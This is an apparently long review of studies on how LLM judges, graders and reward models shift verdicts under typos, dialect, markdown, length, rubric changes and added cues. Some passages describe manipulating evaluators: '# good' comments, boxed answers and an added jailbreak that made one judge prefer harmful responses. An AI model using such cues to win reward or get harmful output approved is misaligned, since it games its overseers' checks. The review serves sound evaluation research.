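The meaning of the shift is less clear. Llama's verdicts moved mainly towards the person listed second. Under combined noise, 258 of the 288 newly biased verdicts pointed to the second person. Another 135 verdicts moved from the first person to the second, against 48 the other way. Overall, the second person gained 345 verdicts and the first lost 57. On clean text, Llama already picked the second person about twice as often as the first, while GPT-5.4 split almost evenly on the same responses. The order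 of the names has nothing to do with the content, so swapping them would be an obvious test, which Ryu and colleagues suggest but did not run.

They conclude that bias measured on noisy text is "systematically overestimated". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a fragile judge reports more bias on noisy text than on clean text. The judge's verdicts on clean text may also be wrong. Llama labelled 44.7% of the clean responses biased and GPT-5.4 labelled 50.2%, so if GPT-5.4's total is about right, typos brought Llama's total closer to the truth. That wouldn't make Llama's individual verdicts more accurate, but it means the shift alone can't show whether the final figure is too high.

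The researchers acknowledge several gaps besides not checking whether the noisy responses kept their meaning. They counted any move from neutral to one of the two people, regardless of whether the stereotype would target that person. The judges may also have matched a garbled name to the option that looked most like it, which would be a reading error that had little to do with stereotypes. All the responses came from one model, which was also the most fragile judge.

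The shift also varied by topic. Pooled across the four judges, combined noise turned 10.2% of the neutral verdicts on religion into biased ones, but only 3.7% of those on age. Most of these flips came from Llama and Qwen. If someone used a fragile judge to compare the two topics on a badly spelled forum, part of any difference they found could come from the spelling.

### Lower marks for informal essays

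When AI judges mark answers for quality, they tend to give rough writing lower marks. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 20 maths questions, 20 Python tasks and 20 essay prompts. They rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar and spelling errors, once in informal language, and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The non-native version of one algebra answer, for example, includes the phrase "2x is becoming 8".

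Two open models, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version on a scale of 1 to 10. Their instructions were to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English, but they still lowered the essay marks.

| Grader | Style of essay | Average loss | Cohen's d | Essays that lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Informal | 1.90 | 4.25 | 19 or 20 of 20 |
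| LLaMA | Non-native | 1.35 | 2.30 | 19 or 20 of 20 |
| LLaMA | Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 12 of 20 |
| Qwen | Informal | 1.20 | 2.29 | 19 or 20 of 20 |
| Qwen | Non-native | 0.90 | 2.92 | 18 of 20 |
| Qwen | Grammar errors | 0.30 | 0.64 | 6 of 20 |

Cohen's d measures effect size, here as the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. It can be very large even when the average loss is modest, if almost every essay loses about that much. That is why Qwen's loss of 0.90 points for non-native phrasing has a higher d than LLaMA's loss of 1.35.

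The last column is derived from the paper's figures, not reported there. Marks are whole numbers, so only a few patterns of changes could produce both the reported average and the reported effect size. For Qwen and non-native phrasing, 18 essays must have lost exactly one point and two must have stayed the same. By the same arithmetic, no essay gained marks in any of the six conditions, so every change was downward, although there are only 20 essays.

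The paper slightly oversimplifies these results. Its results section describes all six essay effects as larger than 0.8, the usual threshold for a "large" effect, but the effect of grammar errors on Qwen was 0.64. (The abstract has this right.) The conclusion describes the marking in maths and programming as fair regardless of style, but Qwen took an average of 0.40 points off maths answers with non-native phrasing (effect size 0.59; p = 0.017, below the paper's own 5% threshold).

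Neither exception is strong evidence on its own. The study ran 18 tests, so about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance if style had no effect. A strict correction for the number of tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. Five of the six essay results meet that threshold, but Qwen's maths result and its result for grammar errors in essays (p = 0.010) do not.

The general contrast between subjects still looks real. Programming marks hardly moved, and in maths the only other sizeable loss was LLaMA's 0.35 points for informal language, which varied too much between answers to distinguish from chance. The near-full marks that the graders gave most maths answers can't explain the lack of a penalty, because those marks had plenty of room to fall.

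A more serious problem is that rewriting an essay can change its quality. The equation 2x = 8 is the same in any style, but an argument about a social issue can easily lose precision when someone turns it into slang. The researchers wrote the rewrites themselves and assigned human marks to the questions rather than to each version, so the study doesn't show whether teachers with the same instructions would also have taken a point or two off the informal essays. The study also didn't test the judges without the instruction to ignore style, so the instruction may have reduced the penalty without removing it.

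### When accuracy falls but the direction is missing

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, altered pupils' short answers to science questions and had Qwen 2.5 72B mark them against a reference answer. Typos, character errors like those scanning software makes, and extra words that added nothing to the answer all lowered the grader's agreement with the human labels. Hyphens and unusual characters made almost no difference.

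These results don't show whether typos make the grader stricter or more lenient, because accuracy falls both when it rejects right answers and when it accepts wrong ones. The grader was more lenient than the human markers on clean answers under the most detailed marking scheme, so it is not obvious which error would be more common.

The paper describes two right answers that the grader rejected after an edit. Both edits were synonym replacements, the type that lowered accuracy the most, and both damaged the answer. In one, the program turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", which the grader was correct to reject because the question was about a motor. The other edit made an answer about the hardness of topaz almost unreadable, and the grader then faulted the pupil for naming quartz, a word that does not appear in the answer. The edits themselves therefore caused some of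 the fall in accuracy for synonyms. The typo results are less affected by this problem, but they would be much more useful with separate counts of right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted.

### Patient messages

In medical triage, where a model decides how much care a patient needs, the direction of an error can matter more than its frequency. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages about cancer treatment and posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Four language models gave advice in response to each message. A smaller model then extracted yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they needed a test or other resource.

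The researchers ran the original messages repeatedly and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit, so their figures show how much the edits added to run-to-run noise. The table shows results for four of the nine edits on the question about managing at home.

| Edit | Extra changes in either direction (percentage points) | Extra changes towards less care (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
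| Typos in 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |

The 1.0 for typos is not statistically different from zero. Typos clearly made the advice less stable, but there is no good evidence that they made the models send more people home. Writing everything in lower case changed about as many recommendations as typos did, and most of the extra changes were towards less care.

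Much of the public discussion of this study confused the two columns, which is the same mistake as treating a flip rate as a directional shift. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage across all nine edits, but the paper uses that range for changes in either direction.

There is still some evidence of an overall shift towards less care. The researchers found that the edits left overall accuracy about the same but increased the number of patients who wrongly received less care. If the total number of errors stayed the same, errors in the other direction must have become rarer. But the researchers explicitly decline to claim that any particular edit has a consistent direction, which seems right given the results for typos.

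*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found a tendency in the opposite direction. It compared five models with ten physicians on the same three questions. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did on the original messages, and changes to the patient's tone or gender often made this worse. The study did not test typos, and its models and prompts differed from the earlier study's, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

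The same edit could push similar cases in different directions. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the message sounded more uncertain, all five models switched to recommending a test or other resource, which the physicians considered unnecessary. Another had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. When that message sounded more uncertain, four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and a test, although the physicians wanted both.

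The physicians' answers also provide a check that the bias-labelling and essay studies lack. A patient who sounds less sure of their symptoms might need different care, so a model could be right to change its advice. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. This shows that the models reacted to differences that experts mostly ignored, although it doesn't prove that the two versions were medically equivalent.

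### Dialect

Typos are accidents, but many people write non-standard English on purpose or because it is the English they speak. If a judge treats their spelling and vocabulary as a sign of something bad, its verdicts shift against the same group every time.

Ryu and colleagues review earlier evidence of this. Offensive-language classifiers have flagged African American English up to twice as often as other text. Later work found that language models judged speakers of African American English much more negatively than speakers of Standard American English when both said the same thing. That research concerns how models treat the writer. The bias-labelling experiment tests whether surface noise changes a verdict about the people described in the text, and a judge could be fair in one respect and unreliable in the other.

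The colloquial noise in their own experiment is the closest to dialect. It replaces fillers such as "lol" with short words from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, such as "lah", "yaar" and "abi". At intensity 0.3, it turned 487 neutral verdicts into biased ones across the four judges and 54 biased verdicts into neutral ones. Ordinary informal spelling turned 433 neutral verdicts into biased ones and 53 biased verdicts into neutral ones. So the judges seem to have reacted to departures from standard written English in general, and the choice of filler seems to have made little difference.

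This is only a rough substitute for real dialect. The program mixed words from three regions in the same texts. Ryu and colleagues kept the grammar standard, partly because changing it might change the content and partly because they did not want to treat the grammar of a stigmatised dialect as "noise". The penalty for non-native phrasing in essays does involve grammar, but researchers made up those sentences too. A stronger test would use texts by actual speakers, paired with standard versions that other speakers had checked for equivalent meaning.

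### Do more robust judges lean less?

Typos and informal spelling do not shift verdicts in one consistent direction. They make fragile judges more likely to answer "biased" in the labelling task, and rough language lowers essay marks. In patient messages, typos change many recommendations without a clear direction, and for short science answers the direction is unknown. Maths and programming marks barely change.

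The directional shift in a judge's yes-or-no verdicts cannot exceed its flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after a harmless edit. A robust judge rarely changes its verdict, so its shift must be small. With typos at intensity 0.3, Gemma changed 1.2% of its verdicts, so its shift could be at most 1.2 percentage points. Llama changed 10.7%, and its shift was 6.2 points.

It is less certain that a more robust judge's flips are also more balanced. From Llama to Qwen to Gemma, the flip rate falls and the split becomes more even. But GPT-5.4 had the most even split, though its flip rate, 1.7%, was slightly higher than Gemma's. Its flip rate stayed between 1.7% and 2.1% for all five kinds of noise at this intensity, so many of its flips may be ordinary run-to-run variation, which would tend to go both ways. GPT-5.4 was not among the judges that ran with greedy decoding, and the researchers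 don't report a repeat run on clean text, which could settle this. Four judges that differ in age, size and maker are too few to establish a general rule.

Size alone may not stop a judge from penalizing informal writing. The two essay graders had about nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, yet both lowered the mark of nearly every informal essay. They are older models, and the study included none of the strongest commercial ones, so a newer grader might do better.

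Robustness is also of little use if the judge is inaccurate. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the medical model MedGemma lost only 1.3 points of accuracy on the cases where the physicians' recommendation stayed the same. But it agreed with the physicians' majority on only 74% of the original decisions, the lowest of the five models, compared with about 90% for individual physicians.

### When the rubric asks for correct spelling

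A lower mark for bad spelling is not always an error. In Estonia's school-leaving exams, spelling is part of what the examiners want to measure. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, used the official rubrics to mark about 1,500 trial essays with language models. The rubric for 15- and 16-year-olds awards 27 points:

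- 12 for content and structure, including the argument and the use of sources;
- 6 for vocabulary and sentence structure;
- 9 for spelling, punctuation and formatting.

Typos should lower the spelling score, but they should lower the argument score only if they make the argument impossible to follow. Suppose an essay gains enough typos to drop from 3 points to 1 for spelling. Its total should fall by 2. If the total falls by 3 because the judge also takes a point off the argument for looking careless, that extra deduction is a mistake.

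The size of the penalty also has to match the rubric. The Estonian instructions tell markers to count repeated mistakes of the same type only once, so a pupil who makes the same spelling mistake ten times should lose no more than one who makes it once. A judge that reacts to how untidy the whole text looks could easily take off more.

Karjus and colleagues sent each essay to the model nine times, once for each criterion, so that the score for one criterion would not affect the others. This makes it easier to see which criteria lost marks, but the model still reads the misspelled essay every time. The essay graders in Jadhav and colleagues' study penalised the language even though they were instructed to mark only the content. To find out whether an exam judge does the same, researchers would have to add typos to a set of essays and check each criterion separately. The spelling scores should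 fall by the amount the rubric specifies, and the average score for the argument should stay the same.

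## How paraphrase, layout and added cues move scores

A judge that takes marks off for a typo may only be applying its instructions too broadly, but bullet points, blank lines and synonyms can also change verdicts, even though they aren't mistakes. Some experiments on these layout and wording edits recorded which way the verdicts moved. Many others recorded only how often a verdict changed or how often the judge was right, so their results show instability but not a directional shift.

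### Markdown and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five LLM graders prefer answers written in markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Each grader compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. The style score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, so a grader with no preference scores 0 and one that always chooses markdown scores 1.

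A second set of 50 pairs tested length. The longer answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one, with more elaboration but no new facts. Both scores can be positive or negative, so they measure a directional shift.

| Grader | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
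| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Earlier researchers paid a lot of attention to position bias in LLM graders, a preference for whichever answer comes first. When Soumik showed five graders two identical answers, their position scores were no larger than 0.04. All five had a larger preference for markdown. The paper also describes the markdown preference as larger than the length preference in every grader, but it was slightly smaller for Llama.

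Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not necessarily an error. To check this, two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of the same pairs, and four other graders chose it in 73% to 97%. The graders at the top of that range clearly favored markdown more than the two people did. The evidence is weak at the bottom of the range, because 73% is 22 of the 30 pairs, only about five more than the people chose.

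Claude's length score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means that it chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one. If it never declared a tie, the split was 28 to 22, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. With many ties, the evidence for a preference would be stronger. Llama's score of +0.44 would be a split of 36 to 14 without ties, which would happen by chance well under 1% of the time. So Llama clearly prefers longer answers, and does so more than Claude, which may have no length preference at all.

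The sign of such a score is easy to get wrong. One of the paper's main claims is still that all five graders prefer concise answers, which contradicts its own results. The claim seems to be left over from an earlier calculation that confused length with position, since the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. When Soumik matched each verdict to the answer that was actually longer, three of the five graders favoured longer answers.

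A grader that favours length could still be responding to content. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length, so it was missing information. All five graders chose the full answer in at least 88% of these pairs. Llama and the Gemini models therefore seem to reward both completeness and padding.

### Lists, professional tone and reversal rates

In *Auditing the Judge*, researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University looked for features of presentation that sway LLM graders, without starting from a list of known biases. They first collected cases where graders and people disagreed, and identified features that might explain why. They then took cases where the two agreed, edited the answers to change one feature, and observed how the graders' choices changed.

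EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports results from a November 2026 preprint. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of choices on average, compared with 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. GPT-4o was particularly sensitive to lists, reversing its choice in 39.4% of those rewrites. In a separate test, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of its choices.

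These flip rates would measure a pull towards lists if the researchers rewrote only the losing answer in each pair, because every flip would then be a win for the new list. EconoTimes doesn't say which answer they rewrote. It also gives no flip rate for unedited answers, so some flips could be run-to-run noise.

The grader agreed with the human choice in every starting case, so any reversal also moves away from that choice. The edits look harmful whichever style the grader prefers, because there were no wrong choices for them to correct.

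GPT-4o reversed more than a third of its choices when answers changed length, but its length score in Soumik's experiment was only −0.04. These results could both be right if GPT-4o often reacts to length but sometimes favours the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. However, the two studies used different texts and instructions, and rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list may change more than its markup.

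### Blank lines and paraphrases

Dev and colleagues' toolkit makes much smaller edits to layout, such as extra blank lines, and compares them with paraphrases and changes in length. The team ran it on four LLM graders: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The graders marked school essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes-or-no verdicts on two sets of potentially dangerous responses, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often the graders gave the expected mark or verdict, averaged over all four. The ranges cover three types of layout edit. The HarmBench figure for shorter versions comes from the graders' overall averages, because it is missing from the paper's list of results by test.

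| Version | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text, repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout edits | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | 71.7% | 72.5% |

The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that layout edits disrupt graders more than paraphrases do. On the essays, graders matched the expected mark only 37.5% of the time even when nothing had changed, about as low as with the worst layout edit, so there is no sign that blank lines or spaces made the marks worse. HarmBench supports the conclusion better, because all three layout edits scored below the repeated text and the paraphrases did not. On FORTRESS the opposite holds, as paraphrases scored 26 points below the repeated text and layout edits at most 11 points below.

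Most of these tests used about ten texts, so one text can change a grader's result by ten percentage points. Small samples probably also explain why the graders did better on paraphrased essays than on unedited ones.

None of these figures shows whether scores shifted up or down. A grader that marks every reformatted essay one point too high gets the same match rate as one that marks them all one point too low. The paper also reports the average size of the errors in essay marks, which for Claude was 1.7 points after one of the layout edits, compared with 0.9 for repeated unedited essays. This average also ignores whether each mark was too high or too low.

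In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon (2025) found that superficial differences between programs led LLM graders to score some programs unfairly high and others unfairly low. Telling the graders to write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem.

### Reward models under 28 edits

Wu and colleagues built the largest set of edits, reWordBench, which alters prompts and responses in 28 ways. Nine of the edits follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Ten imitate naturally occurring noise, including paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors. The other nine are specific to code, maths or safety.

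The researchers tested ten judges. Seven are reward models that return a number, and three are language models that choose between two responses. Each item has a better and a worse response, and the main measure is ranking accuracy, the share of items on which the judge prefers the better response. The table shows how accuracy changed for three of the judges.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward (8B) | InternLM2 (20B) | Skywork-Critic (70B) |
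|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the better program, "# good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

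The ten quotation marks hardly affected the rankings. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points across all ten judges. The scores were less stable, and Wu and colleagues note that some edits changed them drastically with little effect on accuracy.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy much more, but this test can't show whether responses score higher or lower after a language model rewrites them. Suppose the better response scores 0.8 and the worse one 0.6. After paraphrasing, they might score 0.6 and 0.7, which lowers the average, or 0.9 and 1.0, which raises it. The order reverses in both cases, so each counts as one lost item.

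Some of the loss may also come from real changes in the responses. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers made only small-scale manual checks of whether the meaning stayed the same. If paraphrasing improved a clumsy response more than a good one, the real difference in quality between them would have shrunk.

The results for lookalike characters are easier to interpret because a person can't see the change. The program replaced ordinary letters with nearly identical ones from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е" for the Latin "e". Accuracy fell to little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This would happen if the judges could no longer read the text, and it is compatible with errors in random directions.

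### When a fall in accuracy does have a direction

Random errors can lower a judge's accuracy to about 50%, but not normally far below that. If a judge prefers the worse response 78% of the time, it must be favouring some feature of the worse response or penalising some feature of the better one. Three of the edits to code and maths show what that feature was, because they changed the two responses differently.

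The most striking example is code comments, which have no effect when a program runs. Adding "# bad" after every line of both programs made little difference to most judges. When the worse program's comments were changed to "# good" and the better program's stayed "# bad", eight of the ten judges preferred the worse program more often than not. The favourable comments shifted preferences towards that program, but this comparison can't separate the effect of "good" raising one score from that of "bad" lowering the other.

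In another edit, the researchers appended the worse program to the better one, and the better program to the worse one. Only the first program in each response would run, because it ends with a command that returns a result. The two responses contained the same code in opposite orders, so a judge that ignored order should be right about half the time. Four of the judges scored between 47% and 50%. But Skywork-Reward scored 15% and another reward model, URM, scored 13%, so they strongly preferred the response that ended with the better program, even though that program would never run.

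The maths edit swapped the format of the final answers. In the original benchmark, every correct solution had its answer in a box and every wrong one had it under an "Answer" heading. After the swap, accuracy fell for nine of the ten judges. This is the only edit for which the paper describes in words how the scores moved. The judges gave correct solutions lower rewards without the box and wrong solutions higher rewards with it, which is a directional shift towards the boxed format. Part of their high accuracy on the original items therefore probably came from recognising the box.

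Adding text that doesn't change the meaning can raise a reward model's accuracy as well as lower it. The reward model QRM chose the better program 70% of the time on the original code and 91% of the time when both programs had "# bad" after every line. Adding meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to ordinary prompts and responses raised QRM's accuracy from 71% to 83% but lowered Skywork-Reward's from 92% to 85%. Wu and colleagues don't explain QRM's improvement.

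### Changing the judge's instructions

Scores can also shift when the answers stay the same and only the instructions to the judge change. These instructions often include a few example answers with verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in those examples affects the judge.

The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared short answers to questions about videos with the reference answers and accepted or rejected each one. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements. The table shows the results for the dataset NExT-QA, where the final labels were "accept" for 56.5% of the answers.

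| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With mostly "yes" examples, the judge accepted 29.5 percentage points more answers than the human standard did. On the other dataset, MSVD-QA, the difference was 19.5 points. Mostly "no" examples did not cause a matching fall on either dataset, so the shift went only toward acceptance within the range the study tested.

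The judge made a similar number of mistakes with each set of examples. It got 73 of the 200 verdicts wrong with mostly "yes" examples, and 82 and 69 wrong with the two balanced sets. With balanced examples, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out, so the overall acceptance rate was close to correct even though more than a third of the verdicts were wrong. With mostly "yes" examples, nearly all the mistakes were in the same direction. Someone who checked only the judge's accuracy could have missed this shift.

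Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so "yes" examples reinforce that lean while "no" examples have to overcome it first. Their results provide little support for this. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the human standard on NExT-QA. On MSVD-QA, it accepted slightly fewer with one balanced set and slightly more with the other. A more direct test would have been to record how close the judge was to changing each verdict, which the researchers didn't do.

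Also, only one set of examples has mostly "yes" verdicts, and its mix of question types differs from that of the other sets. The researchers argue that the verdicts caused the shift, citing results with a single example in the prompt. Acceptance was higher on average after a "yes" example than after a "no" example. But there were only two of each, and on NExT-QA one of the "yes" examples led to a slightly lower acceptance rate (58.4%) than one of the "no" examples (58.7%). The shift is too large to dismiss, but confirming its cause would take more sets of examples.

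### Turning the scale upside down

The numbers on a scale are only labels, so a judge should give the same assessment whether 5 means excellent or 1 does. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers while keeping the descriptions the same. To compare the results on a five-point scale, they converted each reversed score $s$ to $6 - s$. A judge that gives a summary 4 on the normal scale should give it 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4.

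The researchers tested seven LLM graders on five benchmarks. Since graders don't always repeat their own scores, they also ran the normal scale twice and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of scores that stayed the same in the second normal run and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that stayed the same after reversal and conversion. A positive $\Delta$ means that reversing the scale changed more scores than repetition alone.

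On SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, reversing the scale lowered Gemma-4-31B's agreement with its own scores by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about four. Gemma repeated 97.7% of its scores on the normal scale and kept 80.8% unchanged after reversal, while the figures for GPT-5.4 were 86.2% and 81.9%. The two graders would look equally robust if only the results after reversal were compared. Across the study, $\Delta$ was positive for 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, and the confidence interval excluded zero for 25 of them.

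This is strong evidence that the labels matter, but $\Delta$ does not measure the direction of the change in scores. If a grader tends to give high numbers whatever they mean, it will be lenient when 5 is excellent and harsh when 1 is excellent. If it applies the unusual scale inconsistently, some scores will rise and others will fall. $\Delta$ would be positive in both cases. The average difference between the normal and the converted scores would help distinguish them.

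In at least one case, changing the scale reordered the systems as well as shifting their scores. GPT-4o-mini's rankings of the systems in BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each task, agreed only weakly between the two scales, with a Kendall's tau of 0.286. Some of the reordering may be ordinary noise.

The effect of reversal also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, it was smallest for six of the seven graders when they checked whether a summary was consistent with its source, and largest when they judged coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a grader is steadier when it can compare the text with something. They acknowledge that this doesn't fit their safety results, where scores changed a lot despite fairly explicit criteria.

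Other edits to the instructions have similar effects. Ahmad and colleagues cite studies in which changing the rubric's order or the score labels shifted the results, and one in which rewording or reformatting prompts reversed the ranking of models. According to earlier research reviewed in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a scored reference answer can pull the judge's score towards its own. If this happens consistently, the same judge could become more lenient or stricter depending on the reference answer's score.

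That paper also gives an example of a misleading cue about the work itself. Two agents with access to the relevant computer system checked whether a database migration had succeeded, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The agent that had also seen a false note from an earlier screening failed the migration with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. One case can't establish an average shift, but it shows that a cue can outweigh evidence the judge has checked itself.

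The same review mentions a study in which LLM graders penalised expressions of uncertainty. The effect is directional, but it is less clear that the edit preserves meaning. "It's probably measles" makes a weaker claim than "It's measles", so a grader could be right to score them differently. If the evidence is thin, the cautious answer is better and penalising it would be a mistake.

### Does the direction carry over?

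A shift often keeps its direction when researchers test the same judge on more items of the same kind. For example, giving Llama-3.1-8B mostly "yes" examples made it more lenient on both video datasets. The direction carries over less reliably to other judges. All five of Soumik's graders had a positive score for markdown, but GPT-4o's was close to zero. Two of the five clearly favoured longer answers, while Claude and GPT-4o did not.

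Judges built from the same model can react differently to the same added text. Skywork-Critic-70B and Meta's Self-taught Evaluator both come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Wu and colleagues gave both judges pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied, and added a jailbreak (text meant to trick chatbots into complying) to the prompt. The refusal was still the better response. Skywork-Critic's accuracy fell only from 92% to 89%, but the Self-taught Evaluator's fell from 91% to 8%, so it nearly always preferred the harmful response. With a different jailbreak, Skywork-Critic's accuracy rose to 98% while the Self-taught Evaluator's fell to 67%. Because the two share a base model, the difference must come from their further training.

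The direction of the shift can also depend on which quality the judge is scoring. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, rewritten peer reviews scored higher on comprehensiveness but lower on analytical depth.

In *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, the company Fronset compared the lengths of the answers that its judges chose and rejected in 22 writing and analysis tasks. The chosen answers were shorter on average in 17 tasks and longer in five. The judges picked longer answers for short promotional posts but shorter ones for promotional messages on the social network X.

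This is much weaker evidence than an experiment with edits, because the answers differed in more than length. In some tasks, the better answers may have been shorter. The length counts may also include text that the judges never saw, since the chosen messages for X averaged 2,471 tokens (words or word fragments), far too long for a typical post. To find out whether length itself changed the verdicts, Fronset would have to test its own judges on longer and shorter versions of the same messages.

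## How symmetric noise becomes a one-sided shift

Typos can lower a judge's average score even if they are as likely to help an answer as to hurt it. The explanation separates the judge's internal estimate of an answer's quality from the score or verdict it gives. This is a simplification, since a language model may not contain a single number for quality, but it shows how noise that is symmetric in the estimates can become one-sided in the scores. The result is still a directional shift because the average moves, but it doesn't require the judge to be biased against typos.

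### Scores near the top can only fall

Suppose an answer deserves 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, and noise moves the judge's reading by −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The judge can't give 11, so the three equally likely outcomes are 9, 10 and 10, which average 9.67. An answer that deserves 9 gets 8, 9 or 10, and its average stays at 9. At the bottom of the scale, an answer that deserves 1 gets 1, 1 or 2 and averages 1.33.

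If the noise is normally distributed, the ceiling lowers the average score of an answer exactly at the ceiling by 0.40 of the noise's standard deviation. The drop is 0.08 for an answer one standard deviation below the ceiling and less than 0.01 at two standard deviations below. A ceiling effect should therefore be largest for near-perfect answers, disappear in the middle of the scale and reverse near the floor. The ceiling creates a shift between clean and edited scores only if the edit adds noise. If the clean scores already vary as much as the edited ones, the ceiling lowers both averages equally.

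One check is to make the judge stricter, so that scores have room to rise. Xu and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1. Unflattering cues had lowered its scores, but flattering cues had hardly raised them.

| Instructions to GPT-4.1 | Average clean score | Change with flattering cues | Change with unflattering cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair judge, score only | 8.46 | −0.010 | −0.745 |
| Fair judge, reasoning first | 8.71 | −0.055 | −0.855 |
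| Strict judge, score only | 5.27 | +0.020 | −0.360 |
| Strict judge, reasoning first | 5.72 | +0.025 | −0.350 |

Flattering cues didn't raise scores even after the average fell to between 5 and 6, where there was room for them to rise. This is good evidence against a pure ceiling effect. The control isn't perfect, because the strict instructions reserve 7 or higher for "truly exceptional" answers, which may have created a lower, softer ceiling. But another judge, Llama-3.1-8B, still raised scores under those instructions, adding 1.15 points on a set of hard science questions when a note described the answers as carefully revised.

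The penalty for unflattering cues did shrink by about half when GPT-4.1 gave only a score, partly because those scores were less spread out. The effect sizes in the paper imply that their standard deviation fell from about 1.5 points to 1.0. Measured in standard deviations, the penalty fell less, from 0.49 to 0.35.

Another check is to look only at answers that start well below the ceiling. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight LLM graders mark 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the answer as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4. This lowered the graders' average mark by about 0.25 points. A low earlier score gives a grader an obvious reason to mark down, so this edit isn't neutral noise. But many of the marks given without the edit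 were high enough for a ceiling to matter.

Of the 160 combinations of grader and answer, 60 had an average clean score of at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of those 60, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points, almost as much as in the full set. The falls tended to be larger for answers nearer the ceiling, but after an adjustment for the grader and the type of task, the data were also consistent with no such relationship.

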